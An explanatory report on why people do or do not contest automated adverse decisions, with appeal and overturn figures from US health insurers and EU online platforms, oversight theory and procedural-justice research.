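# When People Stop Contesting Automated Decisions, and What That Does to Oversight

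## What does it mean to contest an automated decision, and why does oversight depend on it?

Public agencies, insurers, lenders, employers and online platforms use software to decide who gets a benefit, a treatment, a loan, a job or an account. A decision counts as automated if the software makes it alone, or if an official signs it but largely follows the software's recommendation. It is adverse if the person it concerns sees it as denying them something, taking something away or penalising them. That person contests the decision by challenging it as wrong through any route, from a phone complaint to a lawsuit. An appeal is one way to contest a decision, by formally requesting that someone review it.

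Contesting an automated decision can protect the person who does it, and it also informs overseers, meaning the reviewers, auditors, regulators and courts who find and correct a system's errors. People tend to think of protection as the purpose. In 2019 the Australian government consulted the public on an AI ethics framework that listed "contestability" among its principles. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 of the submissions and found that the submitters disagreed about what contestability is but agreed that it is about protecting individuals. The value of complaints to overseers is easier to miss because it becomes obvious only when people don't complain.

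### From a refusal to a repair

In a hypothetical case, a disabled woman receives a benefit that pays for thirty hours of home care a week. At her yearly assessment, the agency's scoring software cuts this to eighteen hours because an old entry in a household register lists an adult son, whom the software counts as able to help. The son moved out two years ago, so the cut is an error under the agency's own rules. Other people are affected too, because the register is always months out of date.

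Before anyone corrects her case and repairs the fault behind it, eight things have to happen:

1. She learns that the agency has made a decision, and doesn't put the missing hours down to a shortage of carers.
2. She thinks the decision is wrong.
3. She knows that she can challenge it.
4. She thinks a challenge is worth the trouble.
5. She files one, in the right form and before the deadline.
6. Someone reviews the case itself and does not merely check that the score matches the letter.
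7. She wins.
8. News of the reversal reaches somebody who can fix the link to the register.

Even if four people in five get through each step, only about 21 of every 100 people whose hours the agency wrongly cut would win them back (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). The software team would learn of about 17 of these cases.

The team has no record of a problem if the woman never opened the letter, believed it, or gave up halfway through the form. If she appealed and the reviewer wrongly confirmed the cut, the record shows a decision that survived review, which counts in the system's favour. If she won but the reviewer restored her hours by hand without telling anyone else, the team again doesn't learn of the error. An error signal is information that reaches an overseer and indicates that a decision was wrong. The overseer gets no error signal if the process breaks down at any of the eight steps, and also gets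 none if the system makes no errors.

The later steps can fail even with a conscientious reviewer. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) write in *Humans in the Loop* that regulators often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring or encouraging a "human in the loop", which the paper defines as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision. Such a person can restore one woman's hours without seeing the register. Correcting errors is also only one of the roles the paper lists. Others include justifying a decision and respecting the dignity of the person it affects, and a reviewer could do either well while overturning very few decisions.

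### Naming, blaming, claiming

Long before software made benefit decisions, sociologists of law were studying how disputes begin. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path from an injury to a dispute into three steps. Naming is telling oneself that an experience was harmful. Blaming is holding someone at fault for it and believing that something might be done. Claiming is taking the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asking for a remedy. A dispute exists only when the other side rejects the claim, which it can do simply by stalling.

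Their example is asbestosis. Shipyard workers who installed insulation took trouble breathing for granted after ten years of work. The condition became a basis for compensation claims only when they stopped seeing it as normal. In the benefit case, naming covers roughly the first two steps. A woman who thinks eighteen hours is simply what people get now sees nothing to appeal.

Felstiner and colleagues argued that most potential disputes are dropped early, before any institution has a record of them. They compared a theory of disputes based only on courts to a theory of politics based only on votes, when most people don't vote in most elections. They also suspected that reforms to the late stages, such as waiving court fees, mainly help people who have already got that far. By the same reasoning, a better appeal form doesn't help someone who never felt wronged by the decision.

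One of their anecdotes shows how many people can have a grievance without making a claim. A Chicago woman whom police had strip-searched during a routine traffic stop described on television how she had won damages. Hundreds of women then phoned the station with similar stories. The number of earlier claims had clearly been a poor guide to the number of grievances, although nobody can work out from the calls what share of searches were unlawful.

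The three stages are a simplification. Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases* draws on 572 articles that apply or refer to the scheme, and describes a less linear process in which institutions, local culture and the people a person talks to all influence which problems become legal disputes. The eight steps above also make the process look more linear than it is. For example, a person may decide that a decision was wrong only after a neighbour has won an appeal.

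### Four reasons for silence

People who do not contest an adverse decision may agree with it, often rightly, since many refusals are correct. But people can also agree with a wrong decision. They may accept it because the process seemed fair, an effect studied in research on procedural justice (the perceived fairness of how a decision was made, rather than of its outcome). They may also blame themselves. A claimant who assumes that she filled in the form badly, for example, will not look for an error in the register. Felstiner and colleagues note that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury or to voice a grievance about it.

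Others do not know that a decision has been made or that they have a right to challenge it. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, on American states that used algorithms to make decisions about people. The states' failures included not telling people about a decision, explaining it inadequately, and giving too little information about how to appeal.

Resigned acceptance means not contesting a decision one believes is wrong because contesting it seems futile or too burdensome. The person has named the injury and blamed the agency, but has concluded that a challenge is unlikely to justify months of paperwork. Lyons and colleagues point out that cost and time deter people from going to court even when they have good grounds.

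Finally, a person may want to contest a decision, and perhaps try to, but be blocked. Lyons and colleagues describe Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users who had dealt with content moderation. Some platforms offered no review. Of the 230 users who appealed, many had difficulties, such as finding no instructions on how to start or getting no answer after filing. A legal right to contest does not solve the problem by itself. Article 22(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain decisions made solely by software, but the guidance on it does not specify how the organisation should carry out its review.

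The four reasons overlap, and one person can move between them. Overseers still need to distinguish them, because agreement is at least weak evidence that the system works, while the other three provide almost no evidence either way. They also call for different remedies. A clearer letter would help someone who didn't know about appeals but do little for someone who expects to lose.

### Leaving, complaining and trying again

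In the 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to a declining firm or institution. People can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain in the hope of changing it, which he called voice. (Research on procedural justice uses "voice" more narrowly, for the chance to state one's case to whoever decides.) Managers can learn from either response that the organisation is doing badly, since departing customers show up in the sales figures.

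Exit is a much weaker signal of error when the decision is adverse. The woman on home care has no other agency to go to. A loan applicant can try other lenders, but the refusal was meant to turn the applicant away, so the departure doesn't look unusual in the lender's records. That leaves complaints as almost the only signal that a decision was wrong.

Trying again doesn't help the overseer much either. Recourse ordinarily means any route to a better outcome, but in machine learning it often means the changes a person can make to get a different decision next time, such as paying down a debt before reapplying for a loan. Lyons and colleagues, following earlier work, note that this assumes the original decision was correct. An applicant who takes this route may eventually get the loan without the lender learning whether the first refusal was a mistake.

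### Three rates

Organisations that do count appeals can describe the same year in very different ways. Suppose the benefit agency makes 10,000 adverse decisions, 200 people appeal and 120 of them win.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal rate | appeals as a share of adverse decisions | 200 / 10,000 = 2% |
| Overturn rate | successful appeals as a share of appeals | 120 / 200 = 60% |
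| Reversal rate | successful appeals as a share of all adverse decisions | 120 / 10,000 = 1.2% |

The reversal rate is the appeal rate times the overturn rate (0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012). A critic can correctly say that the agency loses most appeals, and the agency can correctly say that only about one decision in a hundred is reversed. Neither figure shows how many of the 9,800 people who did not appeal received a wrong decision, so the counts are consistent with 120 errors or with several thousand.

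### Fire alarms and police patrols

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes between police patrols and fire alarms as ways for the United States Congress to supervise federal agencies. In a police patrol, the overseer inspects on its own initiative. For an automated system, that would mean pulling a sample of files or running test cases through the software. With fire alarms, the overseer sets up procedures that let other people report trouble and then acts on the reports.

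McCubbins and Schwartz were defending Congress against the charge that it neglected oversight. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, summarise their argument that private interests can tell Congress when an agency strays, that relying on them is more efficient than monitoring agencies directly, and that an agency that expects to be reported may behave better in the first place. A legislature that does little visible oversight might therefore still be in control.

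Relying on complaints is attractive mostly because direct monitoring takes time and effort. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) point out in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* that direct monitoring also defeats much of the purpose of delegating. Likewise, a company that buys software to save its caseworkers' time loses some of that time if it pays caseworkers to redo a sample of the files. Complaints also help overseers decide what to investigate. Prendergast (2003) observes in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* that investigations in public and private bureaucracies typically follow some sign of a mistake, most commonly a complaint from the person affected.

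Fire alarms such as appeals, though, can reveal wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals, because, as Prendergast notes, people who receive something by mistake do not complain about it. Complaints reveal wrongful refusals only under certain conditions. In Prendergast's model, if complaining is too burdensome, nobody complains. If the burden is almost nothing relative to the possible gain, everyone who is refused complains, and a complaint no longer distinguishes a bad decision from a good one. To keep complaints informative, Prendergast assumes that the burden of complaining is very small, that the consumer knows what the right decision was, and that an investigation always finds the truth.

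These assumptions are reasonable for the questions Prendergast was asking. But the woman on home care is likely to drop out at roughly the steps they take for granted. She can't see the household record, the appeal may take her months, and the reviewer may defer to the score.

Much of the theory concerns false alarms. Lupia and McCubbins warn that an informed third party may mislead the overseer out of self-interest, and Cameron and Gordon discuss judges who dissent so readily that a higher court stops listening. With automated refusals, the bigger problem may be that nobody raises an alarm at all. The 1984 argument depends on somebody being willing to take on the burden of monitoring, and a trade association with a stake in a regulation is better placed to do that than one claimant who has lost twelve hours of care. Deterrence is also weaker, because complaints can deter only the people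 who configure the software, and only if the complaints reach them.

Lupia and McCubbins argue that delegation becomes abdication when the overseer cannot tell an agent's beneficial actions from its harmful ones. An agency that never inspects its software and hears nothing about it may be in that position without knowing it.

A low appeal rate is good news if nearly everyone who stays silent was rightly refused, and in that case patrols are mostly a waste of money. But if many were wrongly refused, the same low rate conceals the harm and the fault behind it. Telling these cases apart requires a count of errors that does not depend on anyone complaining. Felstiner and colleagues sketched the logic with a hypothetical population near a nuclear test site. If 30% of the people exposed will develop cancer, and only 10% know that they are sick, then another 20% are sick without knowing it, whether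 or not a researcher can say who they are. For an automated system, the counterpart of the 30% is an error rate measured on a sample of all its adverse decisions, including those nobody contested.

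## How often do people contest adverse decisions, and how often do they win?

Published appeal rates range from 0.3% to about 50%, mostly because the sources count different things, so no single rate covers automated decisions in general. Many of the most useful figures come from fields where regulators make organisations count appeals, such as health insurance in the United States and large online platforms in the European Union. American patients and their doctors formally appeal a small minority of insurers' refusals and win a large share of those appeals. Platforms also reverse many of the decisions users complain about.

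### Refusals of treatment in Medicare

Medicare is the American public insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. More than half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the cover. For many expensive services, these insurers require prior authorisation, or approval before the patient receives the treatment. They must also tell the government how many requests they denied, how many denials people appealed and how the appeals ended. These figures give the rates of denial, appeal and successful appeal for the same set of decisions, which is unusual.

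The health policy organisation KFF analyses these reports every year. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials (about 470,000) and nobody appealed the other 3.6 million. Of the appeals, 80.7% (about 380,000) at least partly succeeded, so about 9.3% of all denials were at least partly overturned.

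The 80.7% includes appeals that won only part of what was requested. An insurer that approves ten of fourteen therapy sessions has partly denied the request, and if it approves two more on appeal, the appeal counts as a success. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean that the insurer misjudged the case. As KFF notes, the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied.

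The appeal rate has risen by about half since 2019, when it was 7.5%, although it barely changed between 2023 and 2024. The overturn rate stayed above 80% throughout.

Insurers vary widely around these averages. In 2024 people appealed 19.9% of denials by CVS Health but 1.6% of denials by Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group. About half of the appeals against Kaiser succeeded, so it reversed roughly 0.8% of its denials. At Centene, another large insurer, 95.5% of appeals succeeded.

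In traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, only a few services need prior authorisation. The last year with comparable appeal figures is 2022, when the programme denied 72,029 requests. People appealed 6.4% of these denials and won 28.7% of the appeals, for a reversal rate of 1.8% of all denials. Both appeal and success rates varied widely by service. People appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won about a quarter of those appeals. Medical equipment and supplies had the lowest appeal rate, at 1.5%, but the highest success rate, at 63.9%.

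### What insurers disclosed in 2026

In March 2026 a wider group of insurers had to publish prior authorisation figures for the previous year. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collects them for the largest companies in three markets. These companies overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (which covers people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal marketplace (where people buy their own cover under the Affordable Care Act, or ACA).

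The 67% isn't directly comparable with the previous year's 80.7% because it leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests. KFF also weighted it by enrolment, so an insurer with many members and few appeals, like Kaiser, lowers the average much more than it would if every appeal counted equally.

In the new figures, Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage but 54% in the ACA marketplace, so differences between companies can't fully explain why overturn rates vary. One difference between the markets is that a Medicare Advantage insurer that upholds its own denial must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, while the other two markets have no such requirement. The inspector general of the federal health department has suggested that this automatic review gives insurers a reason to consider the first appeal more carefully.

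*Half of Denials Get Reversed* (2026), by the industry critic Wendell Potter, summarises a Bloomberg analysis of the same disclosures. Five large insurers (Aetna, Centene, Elevance, Humana and UnitedHealth) denied more than 10% of standard requests in most of their Medicare, Medicaid and ACA plans. Patients who appealed won roughly half the time, and nine times in ten in some plans. Potter infers that at least half of the care people go without after a denial is medically necessary, but this doesn't follow, because people with stronger cases may be more likely to appeal. An executive at an Illinois medical group also told Bloomberg that about 60% of the cases the group won involved administrative problems, such as missing records, rather than disagreement over medical need.

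Neither analysis gives a new appeal rate, because insurers had to publish the percentage of appeals that succeeded but not the number of appeals. An insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

### Refusals to pay in the ACA marketplace

In health insurance, patients appeal least often when an insurer denies a claim, which is a bill sent after treatment. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, and that patients appealed 262,982 of them, or 0.3%. The true number of appeals is somewhat higher because the government hides counts below ten.

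KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, although its counts work out to 63%. By either figure, patients won a little over a third of their appeals, and insurers reversed roughly one in a thousand of all denials.

Patients who lose can sometimes appeal to an independent reviewer outside the company. They did so at least 5,881 times, or about once for every 14,500 denied claims. KFF couldn't calculate how often they won, but New York publishes outcomes for its own external appeals. ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says* describes a study in which Joseph Dov Bruch and colleagues examined 51,394 cases that closed between May 2019 and December 2025. Reviewers overturned 46.7% of the denials, even though these cases had reached a third level of appeal.

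### Why surveys find that half of people appeal

Surveys give a very different impression. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* reports on interviews with 4,589 privately insured adults under 65 between July and October 2025. About one in five said an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor had recommended for them or a family member in the past year. About half of them said they had appealed.

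A smaller survey from November 2026 produced a similar figure. Shryock (2026) reports in *Are patients giving up on prior authorization denials they could win?* that 44% of respondents had appealed, and 47% of those had won so far. The survey adds little evidence because its sponsor sells prior authorisation software and did not explain in its release how it recruited the 500 respondents.

Part of the gap exists because surveys count people while insurers count decisions. If someone has five claims denied and contests one, a survey counts them as having appealed, while the insurer's appeal rate for that person is 20%. This can matter a lot in Medicare Advantage. If people appealed 11.5% of denials at random, someone with six denials would have about an even chance of having appealed at least one. But at the marketplace rate of 0.3%, someone would need more than 200 denials to have an even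 chance, so something else must explain most of the gap there.

The most likely explanation is that the two sources count different things as denials. Of the reasons that HealthCare.gov insurers gave for in-network denials, 25% were administrative, such as duplicate bills, late bills and missing information, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. A patient may never hear about a duplicate bill, and has no reason to appeal if the insurer pays the original. But the Commonwealth Fund asked about refusals of care that a doctor had recommended. Everyone who reported one already knew about the decision, which is the first of the eight steps to a repair.

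Surveys also use "appeal" more loosely. The Commonwealth Fund uses "appealed" and "challenged" interchangeably, and one participant in its focus groups planned to appeal by having a physiotherapist reword the request and resubmit it. In the marketplace data, a claim that a doctor resubmits and the insurer then pays no longer counts as a denial and never counts as an appeal.

The populations also differ, because the Commonwealth Fund survey excluded people over 64, who make up most Medicare enrollees. People who fought an insurer may also remember the denial better or be more willing to answer questions about it. The survey's response rate was only 14.4% among people contacted by post and 1.5% in its prepaid mobile phone sample.

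Some surveys find low rates of appeal. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance filed a formal appeal. The question covered problems of any kind and asked only about formal appeals.

The administrative rate is a better measure of how many refusals are reviewed, while the survey rate better measures how many people who noticed a refusal acted on it. Respondents also report less success than the Medicare Advantage records show. Among those who challenged a prior authorisation denial, 30% said the insurer approved the recommended care, and another quarter got approval for a different kind of care. Insurers could plausibly count many cases in the second group as partial successes, but patients may not.

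### Decisions by online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users complain to a platform that has removed or restricted their content or suspended their account. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions since the law took effect and that platforms reversed 30% of them.

A more recent tally, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, uses the reports that very large platforms and search engines filed for July to December 2025. Of the 45.3 million complaints with disclosed outcomes, 39.1% led to the original decision being wholly or partly reversed. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without disclosing their outcomes, so the overall reversal rate could be anywhere from 28% to 56%.

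The rate also varies widely by platform. TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions that users complained about, while YouTube reversed 9.6%. The online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5%, perhaps because it readily restores product listings after review. YouTube also made 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that platforms imposed for "manifestly unfounded complaints". It may receive far more baseless complaints than other platforms, or it may be quicker to call complaints baseless. Either would be consistent with its low overturn rate.

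"Reversed" is a clearer category here than in Medicare Advantage. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), a study of the DSA reports, found that only Pinterest reported any partial reversals, which made up 0.5% of its outcomes. According to the study, some complaints never lead to a decision, for example because the user withdraws them, so an overturn rate can change depending on whether its denominator includes them.

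These figures leave out the adverse decisions that nobody contested, so they aren't appeal rates. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the same six months. Its 15.4 million complaints were therefore roughly 14% of removals, and the decisions it reversed were roughly 6%.

This estimate is doubtful because TikTok's figures seem inconsistent. TikTok reported that automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that it later confirmed 97.6% of those automated decisions as accurate. This leaves about 2.5 million inaccurate decisions, yet TikTok reversed roughly 7.1 million after complaints. Many complaints may have concerned something other than removals, such as account suspensions, in which case the true appeal rate for removals is below 14%. Or TikTok may not count every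 reversed decision as inaccurate.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts, but very few do. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 1,800 complaints that platforms are known to have rejected. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them. The European Commission reports a lower overturn rate of 52% for the first half of 2025, based on a smaller set of disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

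The number of disputes is growing quickly. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received 43,000 between October 2025 and September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). It overturned 74% of the decisions where it could review the content, up from 59% in its previous report. The 74% therefore leaves out many cases. For example, the centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two. The figure also covers more than decisions against the person complaining, because people can dispute a platform's choice to leave potentially violating content up (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report*, 2026, covering April 2025 to March 2026). The rulings do not bind platforms, so a user can win and still not get an account back.

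### The figures side by side

The table gives each rate with the count behind it. The reversal rates, and TikTok's appeal rate, are calculations from the published figures.

| Decisions and period | What the rates are a share of | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Reversal rate | Decided by software | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 4.1 million denied requests | 11.5% | 80.7%, including partial | 9.3% | No figure | KFF |
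| Traditional Medicare, prior authorisation, 2022 | 72,029 denied requests | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | No figure | KFF |
| ACA marketplace, in-network claims, 2024 | 85 million denied claims | 0.3% | 34–37% | 0.1% | No figure | KFF |
| Largest insurers, standard prior authorisation, 2025 | Appealed denials, number undisclosed | No figure | 67% Medicare Advantage, 47% Medicaid, 43% ACA | No figure | No figure | KFF |
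| Five large insurers, prior authorisation, 2025 (Bloomberg) | Appealed denials, number not given | No figure | About half | No figure | No figure | Potter |
| Privately insured adults, survey, 2025 | People reporting a denial, about 21% of 4,589 | About half | 30% prior authorisation, 33% claims | About 15–17% of people | No figure | Commonwealth Fund |
| New York external appeals, 2019–2025 | 51,394 closed appeals | No figure | 46.7% | No figure | No figure | ACDIS |
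| Very large platforms in the EU, July–December 2025 | 45.3 million complaints with known outcomes | No figure | 39.1%, including partial | No figure | No combined figure | *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* |
| TikTok in the EU, July–December 2025 | 112 million removals (rough match) | About 14% | 46.2% | About 6% | 93.8% | *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Mobile Marketing Reads |
| Appeals Centre Europe, October 2025–September 2026 | Disputes with reviewable content, out of 43,000 received | No figure | 74% | No figure | No figure | Appeals Centre Europe |

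### Can the figures show what automation does?

None of the sources in the table separates appeals against automated decisions from appeals against human ones, so the figures can't show whether automation makes people less likely to appeal.

In health insurance, even the amount of automation is unclear. KFF found that insurers' median response time for standard requests was about a day, and thinks this probably reflects, at least in part, the use of artificial intelligence and electronic systems. But insurers approve most requests, so the median could be this short even if software approved the easy ones and passed every possible denial to a person. Medicare Advantage appeals have risen since 2019, but these data don't show how many denials came from software at the start or end of that period.

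Platforms disclose more about automation. TikTok's removals are overwhelmingly automated, but its complaint figures don't separate them from the rest. Apple keeps human reviewers in charge of App Store advertising decisions. Rijo (2026), in *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*, reports that Apple reversed only 8 of 370 appeals about accounts, or about 2%, against TikTok's 46%. This is weak evidence that people make fewer mistakes than software, because closing an account is a different decision from removing a video, and Apple may be less willing to reverse its decisions.

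For a useful comparison of appeals against automated and human decisions, an organisation would have to record who or what made each adverse decision and report appeals separately for each group. The cases would also have to be similar. If an insurer lets software refuse only requests that plainly break a rule and gives the doubtful ones to doctors, people might appeal the software's refusals less often because more of them are correct.

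## Why do people accept a decision that goes against them?

Some of the Medicare Advantage patients who didn't appeal a refusal probably thought the insurer was right, or at least that it had treated them fairly. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied this kind of acceptance since the 1970s in research on procedural justice. Their main finding is that people care how an authority decides as well as what it decides, and that those who lose accept the result more readily if they think the process was fair. By the time of MacCoun's review *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), a database of psychology research listed almost 700 articles on the subject. Most of the research is about human authorities such as judges, police officers and managers, and people may react differently to software.

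### Control over the case and over the decision

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker started the field by asking how people prefer to settle disputes. They distinguished process control, a person's influence over the evidence and arguments, from decision control, influence over the outcome. Two people who bargain have both kinds of control. In mediation, they let a third party run part of the discussion, but either can still refuse to settle. In an adversarial trial, a judge decides the outcome, but they choose what to argue. They have neither kind of control when an official alone investigates the dispute and rules on it.

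Thibaut and Walker described such procedures to American students without using words like "judge" or "lawyer", and a strong majority considered the adversarial one the fairest. Later studies found the same preference in European countries with inquisitorial courts. Thibaut and Walker's explanation was that people who can't control the decision value process control because it improves their chances of a good outcome.

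Many automated decisions give people neither kind of control. In the hypothetical home-care case, the woman had no say in which records the software used, and nobody asked her who lived with her before the software cut her hours.

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed a broader list of six criteria. A fair procedure treats people consistently, keeps out the decision-maker's bias, relies on accurate information, gives people a way to get bad decisions changed, takes account of everyone it affects, and respects ordinary ethical standards. The home-care software does well on consistency, since it applies the same rule to every household, but the outdated register makes it fail on accuracy. Leventhal called the fourth criterion correctability. By that standard, offering an appeal makes a procedure fairer, even for people who never use it.

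### Fair treatment as a sign of respect

In the late 1980s the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a less practical explanation. People depend on the groups they belong to, but the people in charge of a group can neglect or exploit them. They therefore watch for signs of where they stand. They notice whether an authority is neutral, whether they can trust it, and whether it treats them with politeness and dignity. Someone who gets a respectful hearing and then loses has still learned that the group regards them as a full member. (Cropanzano et al. (2001), reviewing research on fairness at work, set a moral account beside the practical and relational ones.)

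If Lind and Tyler are right, fair treatment should matter less to people who don't identify with the group. MacCoun describes a survey of union members that found this pattern. Members who thought their supervisors' procedures were fair were generally more willing to accept the supervisors' decisions, except for those who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and weakly with American society.

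Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested whether people value voice even when it can't help them. As MacCoun describes the experiment, students did simulated work and the experimenter set their workload. The experimenter assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

- **No voice:** the students had no chance to comment on the workload.
- **Voice before the decision:** the experimenter announced a demanding workload as tentative, listened to the students, and then set one closer to what they wanted.
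- **Voice after the decision:** the experimenter announced that the workload was final, invited comments anyway, and then calmly repeated the same decision.

Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings, perhaps partly because the experimenter had given way to them. But students who spoke afterwards also rated the procedure significantly fairer than those who had no voice did. They even felt they had more control, although the experimenter had told them they had none.

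This result counts against Thibaut and Walker's explanation but doesn't rule it out. Other research has found that people who speak after a decision often think they might still influence what happens to them. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, therefore asked people directly about their hopes before they knew the outcome.

In their first study, 129 students listed uses for a cardboard box, and the experimenter promised $5 to the more creative half. Some students then explained in writing why their ideas were creative. The experimenter told the others that participants normally got to do this, but that they would write about their hometowns instead. Students who could make their case were more confident of winning, though half of all students would lose either way. They also rated the procedure fairer (6.88 against 6.48 on an eight-point scale).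 Their confidence did not explain the higher ratings, because students who expected to win were hardly more likely than others to call the procedure fair.

A second study with 355 participants also measured how valued and respected people felt. Those feelings helped explain why voice seemed fair, as Lind and Tyler would predict, but only in comparison with people whom the experimenter had explicitly denied a chance to speak. Once they knew the result, winners rated their feelings about the experience at 6.17 on average and losers at 5.51. The gap between people with and without voice was about half as large.

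### What people do about a decision

People risk nothing when they give ratings in a laboratory, so evidence about what they do when money is at stake is more useful here. Some of the best comes from a form of arbitration that American courts have used to reduce their caseloads. An arbitrator hears the dispute and proposes an award, and either side can reject it and demand a trial. Deciding whether to accept the award is therefore much like deciding whether to appeal.

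Lind, Kulik, Ambrose and Park (1993) pooled data on people who had gone through this kind of arbitration in federal courts in nine states. They estimated how strongly the decision to accept an award was associated with how fair litigants thought the procedure was and with the size of the award. The standardised path coefficients, which put both associations on a common scale where zero means no association, were 0.47 for perceived fairness and 0.20 for award size.

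The study is valuable because rejecting an award has real consequences. But nobody assigned litigants at random to fair and unfair hearings, so people may have rated their hearing as fairer because they were pleased with the award. The size of an award is also a crude measure of how good it is, since $10,000 might delight a plaintiff with a sprained wrist but insult one with a permanent injury.

New Jersey's experience suggests that people want hearings enough to change how they resolve disputes. In the 1980s the state required non-binding arbitration for car accident cases worth up to $15,000. Officials hoped to clear a backlog. Instead, as MacCoun reports from an evaluation of the programme, cases took longer and more of them ended in a hearing. The share that the two sides settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, while the already small share that went to trial didn't change significantly.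 When researchers asked litigants what they wanted, the most common answer was to "tell my side of the story". Both plaintiffs and defendants rated this more important than winning or keeping costs down.

The hearings were also quicker and cheaper than a trial, and some litigants may have chosen them for that reason alone. Either way, the high settlement rate before the programme was not good evidence that people were content to settle. An agency that receives few appeals might likewise find that many more people want a hearing once it offers a simple one.

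Feeling badly treated can also lead people to sue. Lind and other colleagues asked 996 workers who had lost their jobs whether they had filed a wrongful termination claim. The best predictor of filing was how the employer had treated them during the dismissal, ahead of how much money they expected to win. Follow-up interviews four months later suggested that bad treatment led to claims more than filing a claim made people remember their treatment as worse. The researchers estimated that employers could save $13,200 per dismissal by making workers feel that the employer had been honest and respectful.

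Research on malpractice claims has produced similar, though less consistent, results. One team compared recorded office visits of doctors who had faced such claims with those of doctors who had not. Primary care doctors without claims spent longer with patients, explained more and encouraged them to talk. The team found no such difference among surgeons.

An overseer who counted claims would be measuring both errors and how politely people were treated. A rude employer's dismissals are not necessarily unlawful more often, and a friendly doctor does not necessarily make fewer mistakes.

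People's attitudes can affect whether they file a formal appeal. In a Texas field experiment reported in *Tax Morale Effects of Perceived Government Spending* (2022), Giaccobasso, Nathan and colleagues told homeowners how much of their property tax went to public schools. This changed how likely they were to file a tax appeal, apparently because people are more willing to pay when they expect greater benefits from the services the tax funds. A tax appeal challenges the official valuation of a home, and school spending is not evidence about that valuation. The number of appeals can therefore rise or fall without any change in the accuracy of the decisions.

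### How much does procedure matter compared with the outcome?

An organisation can choose a procedure, but it can't directly control whether people think the procedure is fair. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) argue in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* that researchers have often blurred the distinction between the procedure and how fair people think it is. Of 500 journal articles they surveyed, only 52 reported experiments that varied the procedure itself, and only three of those looked at whether people accepted the decision.

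The researchers ran 27 experiments of their own in Sweden, then another on a random sample of Swedish adults. In most of them, participants read about a policy decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. The researchers first asked participants which outcome they preferred, then varied who made the decision and what it was. In nine field experiments, school classes received real money, about $290 on average, and had to donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party.

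One experiment with 312 adults shows how the analysis works. Some read that voters had decided on the ban in a referendum, and others that expert administrators had. The effects of the referendum were as follows:

- It raised perceived fairness by 0.285.
- Each unit of perceived fairness raised acceptance by 0.378, so the referendum raised acceptance by 0.285 × 0.378 ≈ 0.108 through fairness.
- It had a direct effect of −0.011, which left a total of 0.097.

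Getting the preferred outcome directly raised acceptance by 0.323. It also raised the perceived fairness of the procedure by 0.196, which increased acceptance by about another 0.074 (0.196 × 0.378). The total effect was 0.397, about four times that of the referendum. Across the experiments, the outcome typically had about twice the effect of the procedure, and in some the procedure made almost no difference. Another paper, *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, reports two survey experiments in which people likewise found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way.

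These results and the arbitration study mostly measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The 0.47 in the arbitration data is the association between perceived fairness and acceptance. Esaiasson and colleagues also found a strong association between the two, and in the experiment above it was slightly larger than the direct effect of the outcome (0.378 against 0.323). The procedure had a small total effect because it changed how fair people thought the process was only modestly, and because their perceptions also depended on who won. The arbitration study didn't vary the hearings, so it can't show how much a better hearing would have increased acceptance.

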